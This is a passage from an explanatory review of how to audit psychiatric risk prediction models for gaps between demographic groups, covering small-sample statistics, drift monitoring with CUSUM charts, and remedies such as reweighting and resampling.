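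An auditor needs far fewer patients to estimate the false positive rate. If the rate is about 5%, roughly 1,800 people without the outcome are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point. The false positive rate is the main measure for a coercive use, so a coercive use is easier to audit on its main measure than outreach is. Small groups can still have too little data. If observation days in the Toronto aggression data were spread evenly across patients, four of the seven minority groups would have fewer than the 2,000 incident-free days in the ward plan above, even before adjusting for repeated days.

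### What "no significant difference" means

An ordinary significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that there is no gap, and with few cases it will rarely find any. The UMass test set for primary care contained one Black patient with a suicide attempt, and the exact 95% confidence interval for a sensitivity of 0% from one case runs from 0% to 97.5%.

An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. The auditor assumes that the gap is larger than the tolerance and looks for evidence that it is smaller. Auditors usually calculate a 90% interval for the gap and check whether all of it falls within the tolerance. The table shows four possible results when the tolerance is 10 points.

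| Gap in sensitivity (90% interval) | Ordinary test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points (−4 to 8) | Not significant | Within the tolerance |
| 2 points (−20 to 24) | Not significant | Inconclusive |
| 6 points (3 to 9) | Significant | Real, but within the tolerance |
| 20 points (12 to 28) | Significant | Beyond the tolerance |

The first two results look the same in a report that gives only the ordinary test, but only the first is reassuring. Equivalence tests need plenty of data. If sensitivity is truly 50% in both groups, an auditor needs about 430 cases in each to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within 10 percentage points. Developers may fairly object to requiring this test for every supportive tool, on the grounds that small groups can never supply enough cases and so no model would ever pass. That objection does not justify describing an inconclusive result as evidence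 of fairness.

Auditors can get more cases by pooling data from several years, hospitals or outcomes, but each kind of pooling depends on an assumption. Pooling years assumes that the model's performance has been stable. Pooling hospitals can hide large differences between them, and pooling suicide attempts with suicide deaths gives a result mostly about attempts.

Partial pooling is a compromise between treating each group separately and treating all groups as one. A statistical model pulls each group's estimate towards the average, and it pulls harder when the group has fewer cases:

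estimate = w × group's own result + (1 − w) × average result

The weight w is the variance between groups divided by the sum of that variance and the group's sampling variance. Suppose average sensitivity is 50%, true sensitivities vary between groups with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the model flagged 3 of 12 cases in one group. Then w is about 0.32, and the estimate for that group rises from 25% to 42%. With 400 cases and the same 25% result, w would be 0.94 and the estimate would be 26.5%.

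Partial pooling makes extreme results from small groups less misleading, and it usually gives more accurate estimates across all groups taken together. But if the model fails a small group, partial pooling will make the failure look milder, so an auditor should publish the raw counts beside the pooled estimates.

### Combinations of groups, and the "Other" category

A model can harm people with a particular combination of characteristics, as with the false alarms for Middle Eastern men in Toronto. Researchers call comparisons of such combinations intersectional. Matos and colleagues identified intersectionality as one of the field's gaps in their review of fairness metrics.

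Eight racial groups, two sexes and four age bands make 64 combinations, and many will have no cases. Auditors can name a few combinations in advance for a stated reason, such as Black men on a ward where police bring in many patients. They can explore the rest with partial pooling, which estimates separate effects for race and sex and adds an effect for the combination only to the extent that the data support it.

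Merging small groups into "Other" gives the auditor more cases but may hide a problem in one of the groups. In the Toronto study, the false positive rate was 8.0% for Middle Eastern patients, 3.1% for Latin American patients and 4.0% for White patients. If the researchers had merged the first two groups, the combined rate would have been about 5.7%, which represented neither group well. Readers would not have known that the rate for Middle Eastern patients was twice the rate for White patients. Alderman and colleagues call this aggregation bias, and they recommend that anyone who combines ethnic categories explain why and how.

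Publishing results for every small group can put privacy at risk, since a table might reveal that the only Indigenous woman on a ward had attempted suicide. Auditors can give small groups' results to a review panel and publish only the combined figures, provided they say which groups they combined.

### Patients with no recorded race

An audit should treat patients with missing demographic details as a separate group, because models may work poorly for them. Coley's study found this for patients with no recorded race, and Roller and colleagues found something similar for age in a German emergency department. Their triage model identified 86% of the most urgent cases overall but 67% of those with no recorded age.

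An auditor can calculate best and worst cases to see how missing data could affect the comparison between the recorded groups. Treating patients with missing data as a separate group does not show this. In Coley's study, the regression flagged 10.0% of pre-suicide visits by Black patients and 27.5% of those by patients with no recorded race, who had nearly five times as many such visits. If all the unflagged visits in the second group belonged to Black patients and none of the flagged ones did, sensitivity for Black patients would be about 2%. If all the flagged visits belonged to Black patients and none of the unflagged ones did, it would be about 61%, almost the same as for white patients. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much the sensitivity estimate for Black patients depends on the race of the patients for whom none was recorded.

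Another option is imputation, which uses statistical methods to fill in missing values from other information. Alderman and colleagues warn that imputation can introduce bias and recommend reporting the method and the reason for using it. They also recommend that patients report their own characteristics wherever possible. For a health system that plans to audit regularly, asking patients is better than imputing the answers, although some patients will prefer not to answer.

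### What guidelines ask for and what studies report

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out a 27-item checklist for papers on prediction models. It asks researchers to:

- describe known health inequalities between groups
- say whether they assessed the outcome in the same way for each group
- justify the sample size and explain how they handled missing data
- say where readers can find the study protocol, or that there was none
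- report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups.

The checklist covers reporting, not study quality. Its sample size item applies to the whole study and does not mention subgroups, so a paper could report sensitivity for a subgroup with one case and still comply, as long as it gave the confidence interval.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging quality, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The questions cover participants and data, predictors, outcome and analysis. According to *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a review that used the tool, a poor rating in any one of these areas puts the whole evaluation at high risk of bias. Moons and colleagues define bias as systematic error, and imprecision as the wide intervals that come from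 a small sample. An auditor needs to check for both, because even a carefully designed study can give very imprecise results for a small group.

STANDING Together has the most detailed advice on groups. It covers naming them in advance, comparing their results with each other and with the overall result, reporting uncertainty, and examining patients listed as "unknown" or "other". It does not recommend particular fairness methods. Matos and colleagues say that both STANDING Together and TRIPOD+AI treat fairness cautiously and with few specifics. An auditor could not use either one to decide whether a 10-point gap in sensitivity is acceptable.

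Reviews outside psychiatry suggest that few published studies do what these guidelines recommend. Rountree and Lin, in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, examined 45 high-impact articles on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19. None evaluated a fairness metric or built separate models by race or ethnicity. They searched for articles in November 2023, before TRIPOD+AI appeared, so their review cannot show whether the checklist has helped. A later review, *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, assessed nine studies of software that reads breast cancer pathology reports. Only one study fully reported how it had addressed fairness, and six did not report it at all.

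### KAISEN, an audit tool tested on simulated patients

Roy and colleagues released KAISEN in July 2026. The tool has five phases: sorting patients into groups, measuring gaps between the groups, looking for the cause of the gaps, trying to correct them and watching for later changes. Its developers tested where these phases fail, using simulated data so that they would know the right answers. They simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 conditions, one of them depression. They compared patients by 15 characteristics, including race, sex, income and insurance.

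The main measure is the equalised odds difference, the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate. To test a gap, KAISEN shuffles the group labels 5,000 times among patients with the same outcome and counts how often a gap as large appears by chance. It then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

Larger gaps were not necessarily more likely to be statistically significant. The gap by race averaged 27 percentage points but was significant for only 11 of the 16 conditions. The gap by food security averaged 19 points and was significant for all 16. Food security had two large groups, while the smallest of the five racial groups had about nine people with the outcome.

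Roy and colleagues therefore calculated a minimum detectable effect for each characteristic, the smallest gap an audit of that size would probably detect. For age, it was 33 points. The observed age gap of 11 points was not significant for any condition, but the audit could not have ruled out a gap that mattered. They recommend reporting the minimum detectable effect beside every result, which is the paper's most useful idea for psychiatry.

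The paper's version of the calculation is only a rough guide. By its figures, 12 of the 15 characteristics had too little data to detect the gaps observed reliably, yet seven of those 12 showed significant gaps for all 16 conditions. That would be very unlikely if the audit had as little power as the calculation implies. The mismatch is probably because the calculation uses only the cases in the smallest group, whereas the test pools three simulated sets of patients and also counts gaps in false positives. The paper's general sample size figures are also inconsistent. The text gives about an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap with 8,000 patients per group, but the accompanying simulation gives 73%.

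Gaps were largest between groups defined by a combination of characteristics, averaging 70 points for race and insurance together. Roy and colleagues did not test these gaps for significance and do not claim them as findings. Much of the 70-point gap could be noise, because the smallest group had about three people with the outcome, and KAISEN reports the largest difference between any two groups. That difference tends to grow with the number of small groups, even if the model treats everyone equally.

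The most worrying failure was in the phase that looks for causes, which runs two checks. The first replaces certain predictors in the disadvantaged group with values typical of the reference group and measures how much the scores change. A large change suggests that the model is the cause. The second compares how far the scores are from the recorded outcomes inside and outside the group, and a large difference suggests bad labels.

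KAISEN was right in all 144 cases where the researchers specified which predictors to examine and built in at most one cause of a gap. When they gave it the wrong predictors, it missed the true cause in all 48 cases, reporting no important gap in 36 and attributing the gap to the labels in the other 12, with no warning that anything was wrong. When both causes were present, it always identified only one.

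A psychiatric hospital would find this phase hard to use because it would have to know in advance which predictors carry the bias, such as arrival with police. KAISEN also evaluates its two checks against a matched set of simulated patients with no built-in bias, and a real hospital has no such patients.

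## How do gaps change after a model is put into use, and how are they tracked?

Performance gaps can widen, narrow or change direction after a model goes into use, and one measure may improve while another gets worse. The most detailed evidence comes from surgery rather than psychiatry. Hospitals can track a gap with a control chart, which raises an alarm when results move further from their usual level than chance would easily explain. But these charts need more outcomes than most mental health services record for a small group, and they can mislead when staff act on the model's warnings.

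### How equity drift arises

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) defines fairness drift as performance that changes by different amounts in different groups. The causes are the same as for any decline in performance. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) lists three: the outcome becomes more or less common, the model's input data change, or the relation between the data and the outcome changes. Each can happen in one group and not in another.

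A change in base rates is the simplest case. If the base rate at the clinic described earlier doubled from 2% to 4% in one of two groups, a PPV gap of more than 12 percentage points would open between them, even though the model's error rates had not changed.

When a service moves its appointments online, older or poorer patients may complete fewer depression questionnaires. With less of this data, the model may miss more of their crises. Conversely, if a new treatment reaches one group first and lowers its suicide risk, a model trained on older records will overstate that group's risk.

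A hospital can also start using the same model on different people. Davis, Walsh and Matheny tracked Vanderbilt University Medical Center's suicide model, which predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one with the outcome. In February 2021 the hospital extended the model to a much broader population, and the number rose to 136, though it was 22 among patients like those the model was first used on. If the newly included patients had come mostly from one racial group, a large gap in PPV between groups could have appeared within a month.

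Monitoring only overall performance can miss changes within a subgroup. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia and de Alfaro, 2024) gives an example from a standard dataset for predicting income. The model's accuracy fell sharply for women under 36 in private employment, who made up about 10% of the data, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The paper's method checks every subgroup that is common enough in the training data and reports drift if any of them changes. With hundreds of subgroups, this will produce many false alarms unless the threshold for each is strict. The method also leaves out the rarest subgroups.

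### Ten years of surgical predictions

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) tracked gaps for a decade at VA hospitals, using data on 1,739,666 operations on 1,041,947 patients. They trained three random forests on operations from 2013, without using race as a predictor, to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then checked each model's performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black patients with White patients and women with men. Other racial groups were too small to analyze by quarter.

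They also ran a second version of each model, which they recalibrated whenever a drift detector found that calibration had worsened across all patients. Over the ten years they recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

The pneumonia model showed the clearest racial drift. In 2013, its accuracy and specificity (the share of people without the outcome whom the model does not flag) were both about one percentage point higher for Black patients. Both figures later fell for everyone, but further for Black patients, and the gap widened, so it presumably closed and then opened in the other direction. Recalibration improved the figures for both groups but did not close the gap.

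| Gap | Original model | Recalibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White patients, pneumonia, accuracy and specificity | Widened | Widened |
| Black and White patients, readmission, accuracy | Stable | Stable |
| Women and men, readmission, accuracy and specificity | Widened | Returned to near its first size |
| Women and men, mortality, accuracy and specificity | Widened | Widened less |
| Women and men, pneumonia, accuracy and specificity | Widened | Widened about as much |
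| Women and men, pneumonia, calibration | Narrowed | Stable |

The last two rows concern the same model and patients, but the gaps moved in opposite directions. The pneumonia model's calibration gap narrowed because its scores became less accurate for men while staying about the same for women. An auditor who tracked only calibration would have reported that the model was becoming fairer. Recalibration then repaired the men's scores, which kept the gap from narrowing. Auditors can't distinguish a gap that narrows this way from real progress by charting the gap alone, so they need to plot each group's figures beside it.

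Accuracy and specificity are almost the same measure here because only about 2% of patients developed pneumonia. The widening racial gap therefore means that false alarms increased more for Black patients than for White patients. For a ward aggression model, that would be the most worrying kind of drift. These results are less informative about missed cases, which matter most in suicide outreach.

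The original readmission model's sensitivity rose over the years. Recalibration restored accuracy but brought sensitivity below its starting level. This can happen when scores have drifted upwards and the threshold stays fixed, because lowering the scores removes some correct flags along with the false alarms.

Davis and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for multiple comparisons, although they used a stricter significance level of 0.01. In their discussion, they credit updating with easing the pneumonia accuracy gap between women and men, but their test found no clear effect (P ≥ 0.73). The study is good evidence that gaps can change and that routine updating may not fix them. It cannot show how often this happens in psychiatry, where labels, predictors and staff responses are different.

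### Why an update can move an error from one group to another

Most updates fit the model to all recent patients together, so the largest group has the most influence. Suppose a suicide risk model correctly predicts an average risk of 2% in each of two groups, and group A makes up 90% of patients. Group A's true rate then rises to 3%, while group B's stays at 2%.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
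|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 3% | 2% | 2.9% |
| Predicted before the update | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Predicted after the update | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

The simplest form of recalibration shifts all the scores until the average prediction matches the average observed rate. Calibration across all patients is now perfect, and group A's scores are nearly right. But group B's scores, which were correct before, are now almost one and a half times what they should be. In the VA surgical data, men outnumbered women by ten to one, and Davis and colleagues think this imbalance probably explains why updating helped men's calibration more.

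Retraining on new data also has risks. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) compared ways of updating a model that predicted weeks of severe high blood sugar in 496 young people with type 1 diabetes. They concluded that retraining on only the latest batch of patients consistently widened gaps, but the results in their table are more mixed. The sensitivity gap between the sexes averaged 21 percentage points with no update, 13 with the latest batch alone and 16 with all past data. The corresponding gaps by parents' education were 25, 20 and 17 points. Retraining on all past data gave smaller sensitivity gaps than no update for every characteristic they studied, and a higher AUC. With so few patients, the ranking of methods could easily differ elsewhere.

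Data from a group with few recent outcomes are also a poor basis for rebuilding a model. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, built a score from US school survey answers in 2015 and tested it on four later surveys. With only 250 new records, refitting the whole score reduced its AUC by about 0.04. Adjusting only its overall level worked better in all 50 repeated trials. Even this adjustment needed 1,000 to 2,000 records to reliably produce good calibration.

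### What is known about psychiatric models

A short PubMed search found no psychiatric study that followed racial gaps over time as Davis and colleagues did. The nearest evidence is *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks Among Patients* (Huang, Goodin and colleagues, 2026), which compares two periods. The researchers trained a random forest on Florida Medicaid patients who had post-traumatic stress disorder and received opioids, to predict suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths that led to hospital or emergency care. The model's sensitivity was 65.0% in test data from 2016 to 2018 and 65.3% in data from 2019 to 2021. The researchers describe error rates for Black and White patients as comparable in both periods.

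That is mildly reassuring, but the study could have missed a substantial change. If the outcome was as common in Black patients as in everyone else, about 54 Black patients in the first test group and 119 in the second had it. With so few cases, a change of up to about 15 percentage points in the model's sensitivity for Black patients could be due to chance. The study would also have missed a gap that opened and closed between the two test periods.

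Studies of overall performance have had mixed results. Ma and colleagues found that their score ranked students about equally well through 2023, with an AUC between 0.85 and 0.86, but overstated average risk in three of the four later surveys. They deliberately left sex and race out of the score, and they say it cannot be used to audit calibration by group. They also summarise two much larger studies of health records. Walker and others found that calibration held up across 10.8 million later visits, with a modest drop in AUC for suicide deaths. Simon and others found stable performance across 13.1 million visits and no consistent benefit from rebuilding the model every year.

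*Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* reports that the model's predictions were miscalibrated in its first five months of live use, either because it had drifted or because it was wrong from the start. After the researchers recalibrated the predictions, the next five months showed no clear miscalibration. In the highest-risk band, staff would have had to screen 176 Black patients or 373 White patients to find one suicide attempt. Repeating this calculation each year would show whether the gap in positive predictive value was growing.

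### Tracking a gap with a CUSUM chart

A CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum) adds up small departures from the usual result until they are too large to ignore. Manufacturers used such charts to detect faults on production lines long before hospitals adopted them. To follow a performance gap, an auditor calculates:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

Here x(t) is the gap in period t, m is the usual gap, and k is an allowance for small changes that don't matter. S starts at zero and can't fall below it. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h.

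Suppose a hospital's sensitivity gap is usually 5 percentage points, so m = 0.05, and the auditor sets k = 0.02 and h = 0.10.

| Quarter | Gap, x | x − m − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The alarm comes in quarter five because the gap has been above the allowance for three quarters in a row, though it was not very large in any of them. A quarter with a small gap would have moved S back towards zero.

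This version detects only a widening gap, so the auditor needs a second chart to detect a move in the other direction. The chart also can't show whether the usual gap is acceptable. If a model has always missed 20 percentage points more cases in one group, m is 0.20 and the chart may never raise an alarm. The auditor therefore also has to compare the gap with the tolerated gap in the audit plan.

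### When noise swamps the chart

The example treats each quarter's gap as exact. If a group has only 23 events a quarter, as in the earlier example of suicide deaths, and sensitivity is about 50%, the gap's standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 0.10, even if the comparison group is so large that it adds no noise. That is as large as the alarm limit and five times the allowance.

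Two numbers describe how well a chart performs. The false-alarm run length is the average number of periods before an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the average number of periods between a real change and the alarm. The next table gives approximate values for the chart above, assuming the true gap either stays at 5 points or jumps to 12.

| Events per quarter in the smaller group | h | False-alarm run length | Detection delay |
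|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.10 | 6 quarters | 2.5 quarters |
| 23 | 0.35 | 40 quarters | 7 quarters |
| 400 | 0.10 | Over 1,000 quarters | 2.5 quarters |

With 23 events and the original limit, the hospital would investigate a false alarm about every 18 months, and staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously. Raising h to 0.35 reduces false alarms to about one every ten years, but a gap that had more than doubled would go unnoticed for nearly two years. With 400 events, the original settings work well. A national programme might reach that number for suicide attempts in its larger racial groups, but a single hospital will not.

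A smaller service could chart the false positive rate instead, which is much less noisy, or pool its results with other hospitals. Checking monthly rather than quarterly doesn't solve the problem, because each month has even fewer events.

### A simulated test in breast imaging

*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) tested CUSUM charts on a model that reads mammograms. The model was worse at finding suspicious images in women aged 80 or over than in women under 50. Its sensitivity also appeared lower for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women, but the difference was not statistically significant.

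The researchers drew 200 batches of 1,000 mammograms from existing data and treated them as a sequence in time. The first 100 batches had the usual mix of patients. In the last 100, the researchers raised the share of images from one of the two groups by 30 percentage points. They set the alarm limit at four standard deviations of the batch results and tried several values of k. The chart detected the drop in sensitivity with little delay and few false alarms.

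However, the chart tracked sensitivity across the whole batch, not within each group. It detected an increase in the share of patients for whom the model worked poorly, not a decline in how well it worked for them. A whole-batch chart would be poor at detecting such a decline. Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women accounted for 67 of the 7,346 suspicious images in the full dataset. If the model had begun to miss all 67, overall sensitivity would have fallen by less than one percentage point. To track equity drift, an auditor has to chart each group separately and accept the extra noise. A sudden 30-point shift in the mix of patients is also larger than most clinics will ever see.

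### When help makes a correct warning look wrong

If an outreach call prevents a suicide attempt, the record shows a false alarm, just as it does when nurses calm a patient they have rated high-risk. Feng, Phillips and colleagues point out that the more effective a model is, the faster its performance will seem to decline.

Unequal help also distorts the measured gap between groups. Suppose a model flags 100 patients in each of two groups, and 20 of each 100 would attempt suicide without help. It misses another 20 such patients in each group, so its true sensitivity is 50% and its true PPV is 20% in both. Staff reach 90 of the flagged patients in group A but only 20 in group B, and prevent half of the attempts among those they reach.

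| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts prevented | 9 | 2 |
| Sensitivity measured in everyone | 35% | 47% |
| PPV measured in everyone | 11% | 18% |
| Sensitivity measured only in patients who got no help | 9% | 44% |
| PPV measured only in patients who got no help | 20% | 20% |

The model treats the groups equally, but the usual audit would find a 12-point gap in sensitivity and suggest that group A is worse served, when it is getting most of the help. If the programme responded by lowering the threshold for group A, it would send even more calls to that group. The measured gap would also change if staff simply got better at reaching group B.

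Leaving out the patients who got help makes the sensitivity figures worse, because it removes most of group A's correct flags and none of its missed cases. It doesn't distort PPV in this way, because PPV is the share of flagged patients who had the outcome. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends tracking conditional measures, which describe outcomes among patients with a given prediction. These include PPV, its counterpart for unflagged patients, and calibration at each score. An auditor can calculate them for each group using only patients who received standard care alone.

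The method is valid under either of two assumptions. The first is that, among patients with the same score, the decision to help is unrelated to what would have happened without help. This fails if a nurse calls the patient who sounded most desperate at the last visit and nobody recorded that desperation. The auditor can relax the assumption by comparing patients who share other recorded characteristics as well as the score.

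The other assumption allows staff to choose patients for reasons outside the record, as long as the resulting skew in the results at each score stays the same over time. The skew then cancels out when the auditor compares one period with the next. Under this assumption, a chart can show that calibration has changed for Black patients, but not the true gap between Black and White patients. The assumption fails if staff change how they choose patients, for example after training or a cut in staffing.

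Both versions need some flagged patients who receive no extra help. REACH VET staff try to reach nearly every flagged veteran, so almost none would be left to study. The researchers found the same difficulty in a simulation where clinicians relied heavily on the model's highest scores and drift was greatest among patients with those scores. Detection took longer the more clinicians trusted the model. Their test on real data was small, with 2,434 patients from a registry of nausea after surgery, and did not compare demographic groups.

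Feng, Phillips and colleagues say the best statistical solution is to withhold predictions for a random sample of patients, but they question whether this is ethical. In suicide prevention, it would mean knowingly leaving some high-risk people without a call. A hospital could avoid part of the problem by recording scores for several months before launch without showing them to staff. This would measure the starting gap for each group before staff responses to the scores could distort it, though the measurement would become less relevant over time.

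### Signals that arrive before the outcomes

Outcome data arrive late. If a model predicts suicide attempts within 90 days, the results for a visit are not complete until three months later, and coding or death records take longer. In the CUSUM example, the hospital would not see quarter five's gap until at least the end of quarter six.

An outcome that can be measured sooner can serve as an early warning. Feng, Phillips and colleagues give the example of checking a 30-day survival model against survival at five days. A suicide programme could check attempts within 30 days as well as within 90. The shorter window gives earlier results, but they are noisier because it has fewer events. Any difference between groups in how clinicians record attempts would also affect these results.

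Other signals need no outcomes at all:

- The share of each group that the model flags is easy to measure precisely. If 5,000 patients in a group have a flag rate of about 5%, the standard error is only 0.3 percentage points. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, a sepsis model's alerts rose by 43%, and its hospital temporarily switched it off.
- Missing data can reveal a change in recording. Ravi Parikh studied a VA score that predicts hospital admission and death, whose PPV fell by about 4% between 2016 and 2021. In an interview in HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI*, he suggested watching the rate of missing laboratory tests and the use of telehealth.
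- Clinicians may notice a failing model before the charts do, as Davis, Walsh and Matheny observe. A rise in the share of flags that staff override for one group is a simple way to detect this, provided they record their reasons.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested a more formal method on data from 143,049 general medical patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The software compared a model's outputs over the latest 14 days with its outputs in the original data to find differences unlikely to arise by chance. It detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic, that did not appear when the researchers analysed the pandemic period as a whole.

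These shifts harmed some groups of patients more than others. When one hospital changed how often it ordered a blood test for heart failure, the model's AUC for predicting deaths in hospital fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system and by 0.23 for those with mental, behavioural or neurodevelopmental diagnoses. Both groups were probably small, so the figures are uncertain, but few people would think to check either group after a change in heart tests.

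Early signals show that something has changed, but they don't establish that the model has become unfair. A higher flag rate in one group may be a correct response to a real rise in risk. Some changes are also harmless. When two of the Toronto hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage, the software detected no shift.

### A written rule for what happens next

An alarm is useful only if someone has decided in advance how to respond to it. Parikh recommends a written plan that specifies when to recalibrate or suspend a model, because hospitals too often act only after a retrospective study has found a problem. Davis, Walsh and Matheny note that research has not answered when a change in fairness should lead to a pause. The following rule is therefore an illustration, based on the two hypothetical models in the audit plan.

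| Finding | Suicide outreach | Ward aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate or missing data changes in one group | Check the data within two weeks | Check the data within two days |
| CUSUM alarm | Investigate while calls continue | Stop restricting patients on the basis of flags, and investigate |
| Gap beyond the tolerance in new data | Update, and call more people in the underserved group meanwhile | Suspend the model until a new audit |
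| Too few events to tell | Continue and pool data | Do not use flags to restrict patients |

The two columns differ because stopping each type of model has different effects. Switching off an outreach model takes calls away from people it correctly identifies without helping the group it misses. Suspending an aggression model returns staff to their own ratings, which may also be unfair, but it stops any additional restraint the flags cause.

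An investigation should start with the data, since a broken link or a renamed code is easier to fix than a model. The auditor can then check whether patients, recording, care or outcome rates changed in the affected group, and whether staff began responding differently to flags. If none of these explains the alarm, it may have been due to chance, and the next period's data will help show whether it was.

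Before releasing an update, the hospital should run the old and new versions on the same recent patients and compare the results for every group. It should also keep the old version in case the new one fails. A commercial licence may forbid the hospital from recalibrating or retraining the model itself. In that case, its only immediate options are to change how staff use the flags or to stop using the model.

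After an update, the auditor restarts the chart with a new baseline gap, which can hide slow drift. If the gap grows from 5 to 8 points before one update and from 8 to 11 before the next, each new chart starts with the wider gap as its baseline. The tolerated gap should therefore stay fixed unless the people responsible for the audit plan openly decide to change it.

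## What reduces a gap once it has been found?

Reweighting the training data, adding a fairness constraint and setting separate thresholds for each group can all shrink a gap, and in several mental health studies they removed most of it. But they often do this by moving errors from one group to another, and none of the studies described here checked whether patients did better afterwards. The best remedy depends on the cause. If clinicians under-record an outcome in one group, developers need a better label. If the scores are accurate but a flag leads to seclusion, changing how staff respond to a flag may achieve more than adjusting the model.

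### Better labels and more data

Two studies of postpartum depression show how much can depend on the label a model is trained to predict. *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models* (2021) used the records of 573,634 women on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and counted a woman as depressed if a clinician had recognised her depression. White women's odds of being recognised as depressed were about twice those of Black women, even after adjustment for risk factors. A logistic regression trained on these records flagged Black women at 0.31 times the rate of White women, and its sensitivity was 19 percentage points lower for Black women.

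Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, instead used 19,430 patients' answers to screening questionnaires. They counted a score above the clinical cutoff as depression, whether or not a clinician had noticed it. This time the gap was reversed. According to Contemporary OB/GYN (2024), the models flagged a larger share of minority patients than of White patients, by 23.8 percentage points, and missed a smaller share of their cases, by 18.4 percentage points.

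The two studies covered different patients, so the label may not explain the whole reversal. The reversal is still what one would expect if clinicians had been overlooking depression in Black women. But questionnaires provide no data on women who never fill one in.

When a group is too small for the model to learn from, some developers generate artificial patients. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, a scoping review, describes a test in which artificial retinal images cut a gap in diagnostic accuracy for diabetic eye disease from 12.5 points to 7.5 or 0.5, depending on how the researchers made the images. This is harder with psychiatric records, because artificial records can only repeat patterns in the real ones, including any under-recording.

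### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting leaves the records alone and changes how much each patient counts during training. Every combination of group and outcome gets its own weight:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients, 800 are in group A and 200 are in group B, and clinicians recorded the outcome in 22.5% of group A and 10% of group B.

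| | Patients | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, outcome | 180 | 0.89 | 160 |
| Group A, no outcome | 620 | 1.03 | 640 |
| Group B, outcome | 20 | 2.00 | 40 |
| Group B, no outcome | 180 | 0.89 | 160 |

After weighting, the outcome is equally common in both groups, at 20%, so training no longer pushes the model to give group B lower scores just for being group B. Group B still counts for 200 of the 1,000 patients, so reweighting doesn't increase a small group's overall influence, although people sometimes say it does.

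The method also deliberately makes the model's scores differ from the records. This corrects the scores if clinicians missed half of group B's cases, but it overstates group B's risk if that risk really is half as high.

The next table shows four mental health tests, with gaps in percentage points.

| Model predicts | Gap | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised postpartum depression | Sensitivity, Black minus White | −19 | +2 |
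| Use of postpartum mental health services | Sensitivity, Black minus White | −11 | −2 |
| Depression on a postpartum questionnaire | Share of cases missed, minority minus White | −18.4 | +1.8 |
| Further benzodiazepines in hospital | Average of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate, women minus men | −4.6 | −0.3 |

The first two rows come from the 2021 Medicaid study and the third from Wong and colleagues. Their models were weak with and without reweighting, with AUCs between 0.60 and 0.64, so they had little accuracy to lose.

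The last row comes from *Bias Discovery in Machine Learning Models for Mental Health* by Mosteiro, Kuiper and colleagues (2022), which they describe as the first fairness evaluation of a model trained on real psychiatric records. They used 3,192 admissions to the psychiatry department of the University Medical Center Utrecht. A logistic regression used data from the first 14 days of each stay to predict whether staff would give the patient benzodiazepines (sedatives that can be addictive) after that. Reweighting lowered balanced accuracy only slightly, from 83.4% to 83.0%.

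The gap in Utrecht was small to begin with. Mosteiro and colleagues treat men as the favoured group but don't say whether predicting benzodiazepines or predicting none counts as the favourable outcome. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model predicted the drugs too often or too rarely for women, which a clinic would need to know before acting on the result.

Resampling has a similar effect to reweighting, but works by drawing some patients more often than others. *Resampling to address inequities in predictive modeling of suicide deaths* compared three approaches on emergency department records. "Blind" ignored race and ethnicity, "Separate" trained a different model for each group, and "Equity" balanced the training set by group and outcome. This kind of balancing can make sensitivity and specificity much more similar across groups, and is mathematically similar to giving each group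 its own threshold. But it can't add information. If the training data includes only 30 Black patients who died by suicide, drawing each of them ten times still leaves the model with 30 people to learn from.

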